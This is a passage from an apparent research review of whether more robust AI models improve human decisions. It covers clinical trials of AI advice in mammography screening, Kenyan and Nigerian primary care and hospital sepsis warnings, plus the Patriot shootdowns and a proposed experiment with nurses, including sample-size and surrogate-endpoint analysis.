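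The other gap in this evidence is time pressure. Goh and colleagues gave physicians an hour for up to six cases but told them to put quality before finishing every case, and those with GPT-4 spent a median of almost nine minutes per case. In the trial on treatment decisions, where GPT-4 did help, physicians who used it took about two minutes longer per case. If they needed those two minutes to question the chatbot and weigh its answers, a nurse with only a few minutes for each patient might get little of the benefit.

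## Trials and observation in working settings

The physicians in the trials with GPT-4 worked on written cases, not with patients. Studies in clinics and hospitals show what professionals do with AI advice during real work, but they differ in how well they isolate its effect. A randomised trial assigns the AI at random, so the groups should otherwise be alike. In a before-and-after study, other changes over the same period can look like an effect of the AI. Observation shows how people use a tool, but there is usually no comparable group without it. An incident inquiry reconstructs a single failure.

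### Mammograms in Sweden

The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to breast cancer screening with or without AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists then read those that scored 10, and one radiologist read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and on higher-risk mammograms the AI also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists decided which women to recall for further tests and worked through their ordinary reading lists without a timer.

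Gommers and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that screening with AI was not appreciably worse. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced the number of readings by 44%.

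MASAI is good evidence that AI can improve final decisions in routine work, but it provides little evidence about robustness because it tested one AI system with one type of mammography machine in one country. The AI also determined how many radiologists read each mammogram, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from radiologists following its marks. Using the AI this way means its errors can affect the diagnosis in two ways. If images from an unfamiliar machine led the AI to give a cancer a low score, the score would reassure the radiologist and also remove the second radiologist who might have disagreed.

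### Eleven-minute consultations in Kenya

Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, provide much of the primary care in Kenya, often without a senior colleague to consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested an AI tool for these officers in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a company in Nairobi. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes in the background and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can accept, change or ignore its advice, so they make the final decision.

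In 2025, the trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the AI tool, and the main analysis covers 9,347 of their patients. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not.

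After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with AI, and adjustment probably reversed the result because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group and only 9% of the others. Agweyu and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

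A panel of family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations and rated the officers' notes higher in the AI group for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness. The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts, which the tool issues when it detects a serious problem. The physicians rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

Officers followed 19.5% of these alerts fully and 57.3% partly, and ignored 23.2%. The panel considered their response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Even if every alert that officers followed fully was a good one, they fully followed no more than 21% of the good advice. A model that made no errors would have improved the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts, but the panel disagreed with the officers' response to 716. (A better model might also catch problems on which GPT-4o raised no red alert, which a review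 of red alerts can't count.)

OpenAI gave Penda cloud credits and technical guidance to develop the tool but, according to Agweyu and colleagues, had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication. It was more closely involved in an earlier study of the tool, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Seven of its 18 authors worked at OpenAI. The study covered 39,849 visits and compared those where clinicians had the tool with those where they did not. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance.

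Both studies found better records but no clear change in how patients fared. In the earlier study, the measured reduction in treatment errors was larger when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the records (22%) than when physicians did.

### The same patient before and after the advice

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, studied 660 visits to two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, in 2025. A community health worker saw the patient and wrote a plan, received comments on it from a language model, and could then revise it. The researchers then had a physician examine every patient too, because someone who only reads the record can't know what the health worker failed to write down. The physician treated the patient and later rated both versions of the health worker's plan without being told which was which.

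Abaluck and colleagues compared each plan before and after AI advice, and randomized only the order in which the physician saw the two versions. The health workers made the final decision about the plan, but nobody used it to treat a patient, and Abaluck and colleagues describe no time limit for the revision.

The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients and the tests they ordered for 33%. They said the advice improved care in 95% of visits, but the physicians saw little improvement. The physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the advice reduced that share by less than one percentage point, which could be chance. The revised plans were 2.5 percentage points less likely to omit a necessary medicine, but they included more useless tests.

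Laboratory results confirmed that the advice did not direct tests to the right patients. In response to it, health workers added 27 tests for anaemia, of which only one (4%) was positive, compared with 11% when the researchers tested adults with symptoms more broadly. Health workers also removed 30 unnecessary malaria tests and one that would have been positive. In that case, the model had correctly advised the health worker to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the health worker deleted the test and kept the malaria drug in the plan.

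Abaluck and colleagues then used GPT-5 to sort the model's recommendations by whether they would bring the plan closer to the physician's own. The last column of the table is calculated from their averages.

| Effect on the plan | Recommendations per patient | Followed per patient | Share followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the physician's plan | 1.98 | 0.74 | 37% |
| Further from the physician's plan | 1.32 | 0.44 | 34% |
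| Neither, or unclear | 0.45 | 0.09 | 19% |

The health workers followed helpful and harmful recommendations at nearly the same rate, so they were hardly filtering the advice. They reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, although 10 of 18 said at the end of the study that it had made errors. Reporting an error required a written explanation, which may have discouraged them from doing so.

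A more accurate model would probably have helped here. If all its recommendations had been helpful and the health workers had still followed 37% of them, they would have made 1.4 helpful changes per patient and no harmful ones. In the Kenyan trial, by contrast, the panel thought most red alerts were already good and the officers did too little in response.

The contrast may be smaller than it looks, because the Kenyan panel only read the records, and advice that seems good in a record may look worse to someone who has met the patient. In Nigeria, academic doctors reviewed the written plans of 59 patients, selected mostly because the physician's rating was severe or had changed a lot. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and 48% of the revised ones. The physicians who had examined the same patients found errors in 93% and 90%, and that difference could be due to chance. Abaluck and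 colleagues suggest that the academic doctors may have better understood long-term risks such as high blood pressure, or that the physicians knew more about what would work for each patient.

Raman and colleagues point out that the health workers' favourable opinions were a poor guide to the effect of the advice. It is less clear whether the academic doctors' opinions were also a poor guide, because nobody followed these patients long enough to show who was right.

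### Warning scores after installation

The closest evidence for the nurse on the ward comes from hospitals that already use AI to predict deterioration or sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

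Wong and colleagues measured how well Epic's model ranked patients by risk, using the probability that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63. At a standard alarm threshold, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis while flagging 18% of all hospital stays. Epic's figures were based on a different definition of sepsis, so the gap doesn't measure robustness alone, but it does show that a hospital can't assume it will get the accuracy the supplier reported.

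A model that predicts when patients will deteriorate had a better result at Kaiser Permanente, a US hospital group. Escobar and colleagues (2020), in *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, studied the system as 19 hospitals introduced it one after another. Among patients whose risk reached the alarm threshold, deaths within 30 days were 16% lower, after adjustment, where the system was running than where it had not yet started.

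Kaiser's model was designed to give about 12 hours' warning, and its alarms went to specially trained nurses who worked away from the wards. These nurses reviewed the patient's record and, if they agreed with the alarm, called the hospital's rapid response nurse. Clinicians at the bedside then decided what to do. The staggered introduction makes it less likely that a single outside event explains the fall in deaths, but other improvements in care could still have contributed. Escobar and colleagues tested the model and the extra staff together, so their results don't show how much of the benefit a hospital would get by installing the model alone.

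Installed systems differ in design as well as staffing. *Factors underpinning the performance of implemented artificial intelligence-based patient deterioration prediction systems* compared how developers had built 12 of them, including Kaiser's. The systems used between 4 and 111 pieces of information about each patient. One relied entirely on what nurses record, and the only inputs the other 11 shared were systolic blood pressure, heart rate, breathing rate and temperature.

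They also defined deterioration differently. Eleven of the 12 included death in hospital, nine included unplanned transfer to intensive care and four included cardiac arrest. Two accurate systems can therefore give different results for the same patient because they are predicting different outcomes.

Some of the differences concern robustness directly. Developers handled missing values in six different ways, and for half of the systems they either did not remove implausible readings or did not report doing so. A reading from a slipped finger clip could therefore affect one system but not another. The review found that developers rarely justified these choices with earlier research or comparisons with other advanced systems, so hospitals have little basis for predicting which system will perform best on their own data.

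### From alarm to action

An alarm helps a patient only if it gives staff new information and they see it, believe it and act on it in time. At Michigan, the model flagged 843 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, but all but 183 of those 843 had already received timely antibiotics.

How a tool presents its advice largely determines whether anyone sees it. Penda's first version of AI Consult gave advice only when a clinician clicked a button. Clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, so a better model could not have affected the other 40%. The version in the randomised trial ran automatically, and clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before they could continue.

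Staff can stop believing warnings when every one is made impossible to miss. While testing the new version, Penda found that acknowledging one red alert could trigger another before the clinician had finished typing. Korom and colleagues describe a "painful cycle" of inappropriate pop-ups, which engineers fixed by changing what triggered a check. A more accurate model could help by raising fewer false alarms, but not if staff have already learned to dismiss every alert.

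The timing of advice can matter more than its accuracy. Penda first considered checking the notes when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and was reluctant to take it back. Penda therefore moved the check to when the clinician finishes a section of the notes. It also preferred a fast model to the slower "reasoning" models that do better on difficult health questions, because it judged that clinicians would not use late advice. A model that is more accurate on a benchmark could well be the worse choice for an 11-minute consultation if it is slower.

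In *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (2022), Adams and colleagues examined whether quick responses to alarms were associated with better outcomes in 6,877 patients with sepsis at five US hospitals. After adjustment, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alarm a clinician had confirmed within three hours than among the rest. Faster confirmation may have saved lives, but staff chose which alarms to confirm quickly, and they may have been quicker on quieter wards or with patients whose illness was easier to recognise.

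A better model helps patients only if the nurse sees its alarms, believes them and acts soon enough. In an invented example, the nurse would miss 100 deteriorating patients without a model. Model A flags 70 of them and model B flags 85. The nurse sees 90% of the alarms, believes 60% of those and acts soon enough on 80% of the ones believed. About 30 patients then benefit with model A and 37 with model B, so 15 more correct alarms help only six or seven more people. If the hospital kept model A but the nurse believed 80% of the alarms, about 40 patients would benefit. The steps may not be independent, however, since the nurse might be more willing to believe a model with fewer false alarms.

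### Ambulance crews and unreliable information

Ambulance crews have less time than ward nurses and less control over what information they have. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 ambulance staff in the United States in June and July 2025. They found that crews rarely used AI while treating patients and mostly used it for training, paperwork or reviewing a case afterwards. Because of this, the interviews can show what crews expect to go wrong but not how often they would follow wrong advice.

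Nineteen of the 25 worried that AI would be inaccurate or make things up. Four said that using it could take too long, especially if they had to check its output against another source. Nine raised liability. Crews expected to remain responsible for the final decision, and one paramedic pointed out that they would be liable even if the AI had recommended the wrong protocol.

These crews already work with unreliable information, because the description of an emergency often changes on its way from the caller through the dispatcher to the ambulance. One participant had gone to calls for abdominal pain and found patients in cardiac arrest. Crews have learned to assess every patient themselves, whatever the dispatcher says. If they treated an AI's suggestions the same way, they might catch many obvious errors, but they would have more trouble with errors that an examination at the scene can't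 reveal.

Stress may affect which checks people still carry out. Several participants said that people under pressure fall back on their training instead of rising to the occasion. Hou and colleagues also describe a simulated heart emergency in which stressed paramedics still completed well-practised checklist steps, but their communication, recall and overall performance got worse. This suggests that a crew is more likely to check AI advice if the check is a drilled step, such as counting the patient's breaths before accepting a low risk score. A general instruction to stay critical would depend on the kind of thinking that stress impairs. Neither study tested this with AI advice.

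### The Patriot shootdowns

Unlike an ambulance crew, who can look at the patient, the crew of an air-defence battery may have only a screen. The US Patriot system tracks objects by radar, classifies them and fires missiles at those it identifies as threats. In 2003 its software followed written rules and was not a trained AI model, but its crews also had to check a machine's answer in very little time. During the invasion of Iraq that year, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing all three people on board.

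In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence published its inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew believed it was heading for them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The system sent a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but no answer came, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The Patriot crew fired in self-defence.

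There was a check, but it gave the wrong result, and the inquiry found that the crew had little else to rely on. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, with too little attention to false alarms. The inquiry thought that with a better picture they would probably have delayed firing while they checked the aircraft's identity. Extra time would have helped mainly by letting them get information from someone else.

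Better classification would have helped too. The rules for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered the many types used worldwide, and the inquiry considered them too broad for the threat Iraq posed. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, described a similar mismatch in its 2005 review of Patriot's performance. The system was largely automatic and its operators had learned to trust the software. That suits a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq they met few missiles and many friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

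That recommendation is reasonable, but we can't tell from the two shootdowns how much it would help. Inquiries follow wrong final decisions, so they leave out the occasions when the system was wrong but the crew held fire. Two shootdowns would mean that crews caught 50% of the errors if they had received four false classifications, but 99% if they had received 200. Without knowing how many they received, q_w could have almost any value.

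The board did roughly estimate a different denominator, the number of opportunities for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions within reach of some 60 Patriot batteries, which created millions of these opportunities, so even a very rare failure could cause a few deaths. The estimate shows that shootdowns were rare relative to these opportunities, but most of the opportunities presumably involved no error for the crew to catch.

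Individual successes have the same limitation. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer at Penda heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and referred the child to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The officer credits AI Consult and says she would otherwise have missed it. The story shows that the tool can help someone notice a serious problem during a routine visit, but not how often it does so or how often it distracts an officer from such a problem.

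### Whether any of these studies compared models

None of these field studies gave staff two models of different robustness and compared their final decisions. MASAI and the Kenyan trial each compared one AI system with no AI. When Penda replaced the first version of AI Consult, it also changed how and when the advice appeared, so any difference in results would be weak evidence about robustness.

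Abaluck and colleagues came closer by testing altered inputs. They kept the health worker's plan, replaced the worker's description of the patient's symptoms with the physician's, and ran the language model again. Recommendations that would bring the plan closer to the physician's stayed at about 1.98 per patient. Those that would move it further away fell only from 1.32 to 1.25, which could be due to chance. Advice about laboratory tests clearly improved. But no health worker saw the new recommendations, so the test did not measure whether decisions would change.

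Comparisons between warning scores have the same gap. Edelson and colleagues compared several scores on the same hospital records but did not test how staff would respond to each one. Even such comparisons are uncommon. The review of deterioration models cites an earlier survey of 14 installed systems. Accuracy after installation had been published for only one of them, and only one study had compared its model's accuracy with that of another installed system.

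## An experiment that could establish transfer

An experiment could make the comparison that the field studies lack without putting patients at risk. Nurses would have limited time to assess recorded cases whose outcomes are known, with advice from one of the two models.

### The claim to test

A testable claim must specify the users, the cases, the change in the inputs, the time limit and a weight for how serious each kind of error is. "More robust models lead to better decisions" is too vague, because it could hold for ward nurses but not radiologists, or for noisy readings but not unfamiliar patients. The hospital choosing between models A and B could test the claim that nurses' errors, weighted by seriousness, add up to less with model B than with model A when ward nurses have two minutes per patient and the patients come from a specialty missing from both models' training data.

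The hospital has to decide how much weight to give each type of error before anyone sees the results. It might again count one missed emergency as much as ten needless calls.

### Two models, two kinds of patient, two time limits

The experiment needs two models that are equally accurate on standard patients but not on altered ones. Such a pair may be hard to find, because models with equal scores on familiar data often have similar scores on unfamiliar data. Researchers then combine three kinds of advice (model A, model B or none) with two kinds of patient (standard or altered) and two time limits (say, two minutes or ten), for a total of twelve conditions.

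Both models have to be real, because a researcher who imitated model B by deleting half of model A's errors would be deciding in advance whether B avoids the errors that nurses catch or the ones they miss. In the earlier example, that choice alone changed assisted accuracy from 81% to 96%. Both models' advice should also appear on the same screen, after the same delay and with confidence shown in the same way, so that only the advice differs.

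Researchers should randomly assign each nurse to one kind of advice and one time limit, which makes six groups. Giving every nurse both models in turn would require fewer nurses, but a nurse who had learned where model A goes wrong would look for the same mistakes in model B. Habits formed under a time limit also carry over, as Swaroop and colleagues found when they added and removed the time limit.

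Every nurse can judge both standard and altered patients, and all six groups should see the same patients. The session would begin with standard patients, so nurses develop roughly the trust they would have on the ward. Altered patients would then appear among the standard ones without announcement.

The unaided nurses' results show how hard the altered patients are for people without help. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) shows why this information is needed. In its trip-planning experiment, 258 people received some wrong advice under six conditions. On the cases with wrong advice, their final accuracy ranged from 21% to 72% across conditions, but most of this apparent difference in q_w was a difference in difficulty. People had also answered the same cases before seeing the advice, and the accuracy of those first answers varied in much the same way, averaging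 47% before the wrong advice and 46% after it. Without the first answers, some conditions would have seemed to make people far easier to mislead.

### What each comparison can show

| Question | Comparison | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Does level transfer? | Nurses' accuracy with a model and the model's own accuracy, both on altered patients | The two differ by more than a margin set in advance |
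| Does ranking transfer? | Cost of nurses' errors on altered patients with B and with A | B's errors cost as much as A's, or more |
| Does loss transfer? | Fall in nurses' accuracy from standard to altered patients, and the model's own fall | Nurses' accuracy falls further than the model's |
| Does the result survive time pressure? | B's advantage over A with two minutes and with ten | The advantage disappears with two minutes |
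| Is either model worth using? | Cost of errors with each model and without AI | Nurses without AI make less costly errors |

The ranking comparison with two minutes per patient tests the claim. The other rows can come out differently. For example, model B might beat model A while nurses without AI beat both, in which case the hospital should buy neither model for these patients.

A statistically insignificant difference would not answer any of these questions, because a small experiment will often miss a real difference. The experiment would support transfer of level only if the whole confidence interval for the gap between nurses and model lay within the margin, for example 3 points either way. It would refute transfer of ranking only if the confidence interval for model B's advantage excluded any value large enough to matter to the hospital.

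The experiment would also measure q_c and q_w with each model to help explain a failure to transfer. If B's advantage disappears because q_w is lower with B, its remaining errors are probably harder to spot, or nurses have stopped looking for them. If q_c is lower with B, nurses are rejecting good advice, and a better explanation on the screen might help.

### Clinicians with two search engines

No published AI experiment seems to vary the model's robustness, the inputs and the time limit together. Rosbach and colleagues used unfamiliar images and a countdown, but only one model. Swaroop and colleagues varied the time limit and the order of the advice, but gave everyone the same AI. The 2021 experiments by Liu, Lai and Tan compared familiar and unfamiliar cases, but did not compare a more robust model with a less robust one.

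The nearest precedent is the search engine experiment by van der Vegt and colleagues. Its protocol supplied the limits of 3, 6 and 9 minutes, and the researchers also varied the quality of the engine. Participants answered 16 clinical questions from memory, such as whether a patient who has just had a heart attack can start nicotine replacement, then answered them again after searching the medical literature. The screen always looked the same, but two engines alternated behind it from question to question without the participants' knowledge. One used a standard ranking method, and the other was an improved version of the system that had won a 2015 contest on clinical searches. On the contest's benchmark, an average of 4.8 of the better engine's first ten documents were relevant, compared with 3.6 for the standard engine.

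Van der Vegt, Zuccon and Koopman (2021), in *Do better search engines really equate to better clinical decisions?*, report what happened. The 109 participants were 85 final-year medical students, 16 doctors and 8 nurses. Searching raised the share of correct answers from 34% to 54%, but which engine they used made almost no difference. (The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts.)

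| Time limit | Final answers right, standard engine | Final answers right, better engine | Right first answers lost, standard engine | Right first answers lost, better engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 51% | 54% | 42% | 33% |
| 6 minutes | 52% | 55% | 26% | 32% |
| 9 minutes | 56% | 53% | 30% | 37% |
| All | 53% | 54% | 33% | 34% |

The experiment can't rule out a modest benefit, because the overall difference is 1 point with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −4 to +6. The steady nurse's decisions on altered patients were 6 points better with model B than with model A, so even 1,653 answers might have been too few to detect a gain of that size.

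Van der Vegt and colleagues found one significant difference between the engines. With a 3-minute limit, people changed a right answer to a wrong one on 16% of questions with the standard engine and 10% with the better one. They conclude that a better engine is less likely to mislead an expert. If so, engine quality would matter most under time pressure, which is what the hospital wants to know. But at that limit, people using the standard engine happened to start with more right answers (38% of questions, compared with 31%), so they had more that they could change to wrong ones. They changed 42% of their right answers, compared with 33% for people using the better engine, and a gap of that size could easily be chance.

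The better engine also lost much of its advantage once people typed their own searches. It had scored at least 33% higher than the standard engine on every benchmark measure, but only 9% higher in use. Van der Vegt and colleagues acknowledge that the two figures come from different questions and different measures. Some of the drop probably occurred because people who got poor results could try other words, and they searched more than twice per question on average.

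The paper's strongest conclusion is that interpreting documents matters much more than finding them. On 272 questions, about a third of all the wrong answers, people viewed more helpful documents than misleading ones and still answered incorrectly. But the measure of interpretation depends partly on whether the final answer was right, because a person could receive a good grade for interpretation only with a right answer and a bad grade only with a wrong one. The measure was therefore bound to separate right answers from wrong ones better than measures that don't depend on the final answer.

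### Time limits and the feeling of being rushed

The same experiment shows why researchers have to analyse time limits as they assigned them. *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making* (Van der Vegt, Zuccon and colleagues, 2020) reports that, after searching, people were right on 41% of questions under high time pressure, 55% under medium and 65% under low. These levels are based on whether participants said, after each question, that they had had enough time, not on the assigned limits of 3, 6 and 9 minutes.

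A hard question or a fruitless search makes people feel short of time and also makes a wrong answer more likely. Feeling short of time would therefore be associated with wrong answers even if the time limit had no effect. Among answers given under an assigned limit of 3 minutes, 53% were right, compared with 54% under either 6 or 9 minutes. This comparison is more trustworthy because the limits were assigned at random, and it shows hardly any effect.

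A tighter limit could still do harm. People took a little over four minutes per question on average, so the 9-minute limit must rarely have made them hurry. The experiment with nurses would need a pilot to find a limit that changes how they work. Researchers could also ask the nurses how rushed they felt, to check that the limit had worked, but they should not group the results by the nurses' answers.

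This precedent shows that researchers can vary a tool's quality and the time limit in one experiment without users noticing which tool they have. Its result suggests a discouraging answer to the hospital's question, but the engines differed in general quality rather than robustness, and nobody altered the inputs. A search engine also returns documents to read, whereas a warning score is a recommendation that a nurse can accept in a second. A better model could therefore matter more on the ward than a better engine did in this experiment.

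### How many decisions it would take

The rate q_w takes the most effort to measure, because it depends only on cases where the AI is wrong. Suppose q_w is about 30%, which is plausible because it ranged from 20% to 46% among the radiologists in the mammogram experiment. In two other experiments that Liu reanalyses, it was 34% for people judging art and 44% for people judging skin conditions, who averaged more than 15 years' experience in dermatology.

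To estimate a proportion p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

independent judgments. With p = 0.30 and d = 0.05, that is 323 judgments on wrong advice.

Judgments by the same nurse are not independent, though. A deferential nurse will accept most of the wrong scores and a suspicious one will reject most, so a nurse's twentieth judgment adds less information than a new nurse's first. Researchers therefore multiply the required number of judgments by the *design effect*, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. With 20 judgments on wrong advice per nurse and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9. This raises the required number from 323 judgments to about 937, which would take 47 nurses.

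If the AI is wrong in 8% of cases, each nurse has to judge 250 patients to see 20 errors, and the 47 nurses together make about 11,700 judgments. At two minutes per patient, the task would take each nurse more than eight hours. The face-matching system had a similar error rate, so each participant saw only two of its errors at each viewing time.

Using more nurses with fewer patients each would reduce the total number of judgments needed. If each nurse made 10 judgments on wrong advice, the design effect would drop to 1.9, and 62 nurses could match the statistical power of the 47 with about 7,700 judgments instead of 11,700.

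A pilot would have to check the assumed correlation of 0.1. In the search-engine experiment, people got an average of 8 of the 16 questions right after searching, with a standard deviation of 2.2. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of nearly 2, so the correlation was probably below 0.05. It could well be higher for judgments on wrong advice, because people differ in how much they trust an AI as well as in how much they know. The search-engine experiment's protocol aimed for 514 answers under each time limit and made no allowance for correlation. This mattered less than it might have, because each person answered only four to six questions under each limit, and comparing the same people under different limits removes much of the effect of differences in skill.

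The models make more errors on altered patients, so measuring q_w there takes fewer judgments. A more robust model makes fewer errors, so it takes more judgments to measure how people handle them. At the same precision, measuring q_w takes about 3,100 judgments for model A, which is wrong on about 30% of altered patients, and about 6,200 for model B, which is wrong on about 15%. Covering both models and both time limits would take about 18,700 judgments on altered patients alone.

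The hospital can learn which model to buy from far fewer decisions. Suppose nurses behave like the steady nurse when they have ten minutes and like the hurried nurse when they have two. The table shows how many independent judgments on altered patients each comparison would then need to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The table uses accuracy for simplicity. A measure that depends heavily on a few missed emergencies would need more judgments.

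| Comparison on altered patients | Expected difference | Independent judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| B and A, with two minutes | 9.75 points | about 260 per model |
| B and A, with ten minutes | 6 points | about 670 per model |
| B's advantage with two minutes and with ten | 3.75 points | about 3,440 in each of four groups |

If each nurse judged 40 altered patients and the correlation was again 0.1, comparing the models under the two-minute limit would take about 32 nurses per model, which is feasible for one large hospital. Showing that time pressure changes the size of B's advantage would take more than ten times as many judgments, so a first experiment might reasonably test only the short limit that nurses actually face.

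The judgments should also cover many different altered patients, preferably from more than one hospital, so that the results don't depend on a few errors. Each nurse would need to see only some of these patients.

### Adding errors on purpose

Researchers can save a lot of effort by including more of the patients that the model really gets wrong, which makes errors more common without inventing any. If 30% of the scores are wrong instead of 8%, a nurse sees 20 errors in 67 patients, which takes a little over two hours. Researchers can then combine the measured q_c and q_w with the model's true accuracy to estimate how nurses would do on the ward.

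This calculation assumes that the two rates don't depend on how often the AI is wrong, and there is evidence that they do. Liu reanalyses an experiment in which 100 people each chose chess moves with an AI's help over 30 trials. For one group, the share of good suggestions dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth trial. The group's share of good final moves fell from 70% to 21%, about the same as if they had accepted every suggestion, then recovered to 33% in the last five trials. The moves that people chose before seeing the advice did not get noticeably worse, so the advice caused the fall.

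The partial recovery suggests that people had started to distrust the AI. If they still accepted good suggestions as often as before, q_w rose by about 15 points between the first five trials with bad advice and the next five. An experiment with many added errors could therefore make nurses look better at catching errors than they would be on a ward where errors are rare. Of the 48 people whose earlier performance was good enough to serve as a baseline, though, only about 8% recovered to 90% of it by the end.

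More suspicion probably also lowers q_c. In the art experiment, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). Liu therefore recommends reporting performance under both correct and incorrect advice, because a screen design that merely makes people ignore the AI could otherwise be credited with protecting them from errors.

Raising both models' error rates to the same level would also distort the comparison between A and B, because it would remove any tendency for nurses to check model B less carefully because it is seldom wrong. The ranking comparison should therefore keep each model's natural error rate on altered patients, and only the sessions that measure q_w in detail should contain extra errors. Researchers could also randomly assign nurses to the natural or the higher error rate and see whether q_w differs. Withholding feedback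 until the end would slow any learning, although nurses could still notice scores that look absurd.

### When a benchmark could replace the experiment

Few hospitals could run such an experiment for every new model, so it would be useful to know when the benchmark score is enough. Medical researchers face the same problem when the outcome that matters takes years to appear, and they may use a surrogate endpoint, a substitute they can measure sooner. *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint*, for example, examines whether relapses in the first year of treatment for multiple sclerosis can stand in for lasting disability at two years. Raman and colleagues compare healthcare benchmarks to surrogate endpoints and warn that a surrogate may only be correlated with the outcome that matters.

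The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. The multiple sclerosis study uses a version with four conditions: the treatment improves the true outcome, the treatment improves the surrogate, the surrogate and the outcome are correlated, and the treatment has no further significant effect on the outcome once the analysis adjusts for the surrogate.

In the nurse's case, the "treatment" is replacing model A with model B, the surrogate is whether the advice about a patient is right, and the outcome is whether the final decision is right. The first two conditions require that model B improves both the decisions and the advice. The correlation condition means that nurses decide correctly more often after correct advice, so q_c is higher than q_w. The last condition means that once we know whether the advice was right, the chance of a correct decision doesn't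 depend on which model gave it. So q_c and q_w are the same with both models, which the formal models also require for a robustness gain to carry over at a known rate.

The crossed experiment could test this last condition, because it records the model's advice and the nurse's decision for the same patient. But a small experiment could easily appear to meet the condition by chance, because it would rarely find a significant difference between the rates. *How to use frailtypack for validating failure-time surrogate endpoints* cites lack of statistical power as a main reason a single clinical trial can hardly confirm the condition. Buyse (2011), however, suggests in *Statistical validation of surrogate outcome measures* that Prentice's definition may have made people too pessimistic about whether any measure could qualify.

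A later approach treats each trial as one data point and looks for a pattern across many trials. If treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more, the surrogate can help predict the effect of the next treatment. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, applies this *trial-level* test to changes in AI products, such as a new prompt or a new model. For robustness, each data point would come from comparing two models with the same kind of users, and would pair the difference in benchmark robustness with the difference in harm from the users' final decisions.

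Schultzberg proves that a measure can pass Prentice's test in every trial and still fail the trial-level test. To see how this can happen with the nurse's formula, suppose the new model is 15 points more accurate on altered patients at one hospital, where the pass-through rate is 0.2, and 5 points more accurate at another, where the rate is 0.6. Final accuracy rises by 3 points at both hospitals. Within each hospital, q_c and q_w are the same for the old and new models, so Prentice's last condition holds, but across the hospitals the size of the benchmark gain doesn't predict the size of the gain in final accuracy.

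Conversely, larger benchmark gains could reliably predict better decisions even if Prentice's condition fails. This could happen if developers who make a model more robust always make its uncertainty more visible too, because q_w would then rise with each new model. The trial-level test is therefore the one that matters to a buyer who wants to rely on benchmark scores.

The usual summary is R², the share of the variation in outcome effects that the benchmark differences explain, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). Measurement error makes it look too small. In Schultzberg's invented example, the true R² is 0.6, but the noisy estimates from individual tests would give 0.24 without a correction. A hospital can't work out from even a high R² how large a benchmark difference it needs, so Schultzberg also uses the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest benchmark gain at which the risk of no real improvement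 falls to a chosen level. With a risk of 5%, the required gain in the example is 6.3 points when R² is 0.3 and 2.4 points when it is 0.9.

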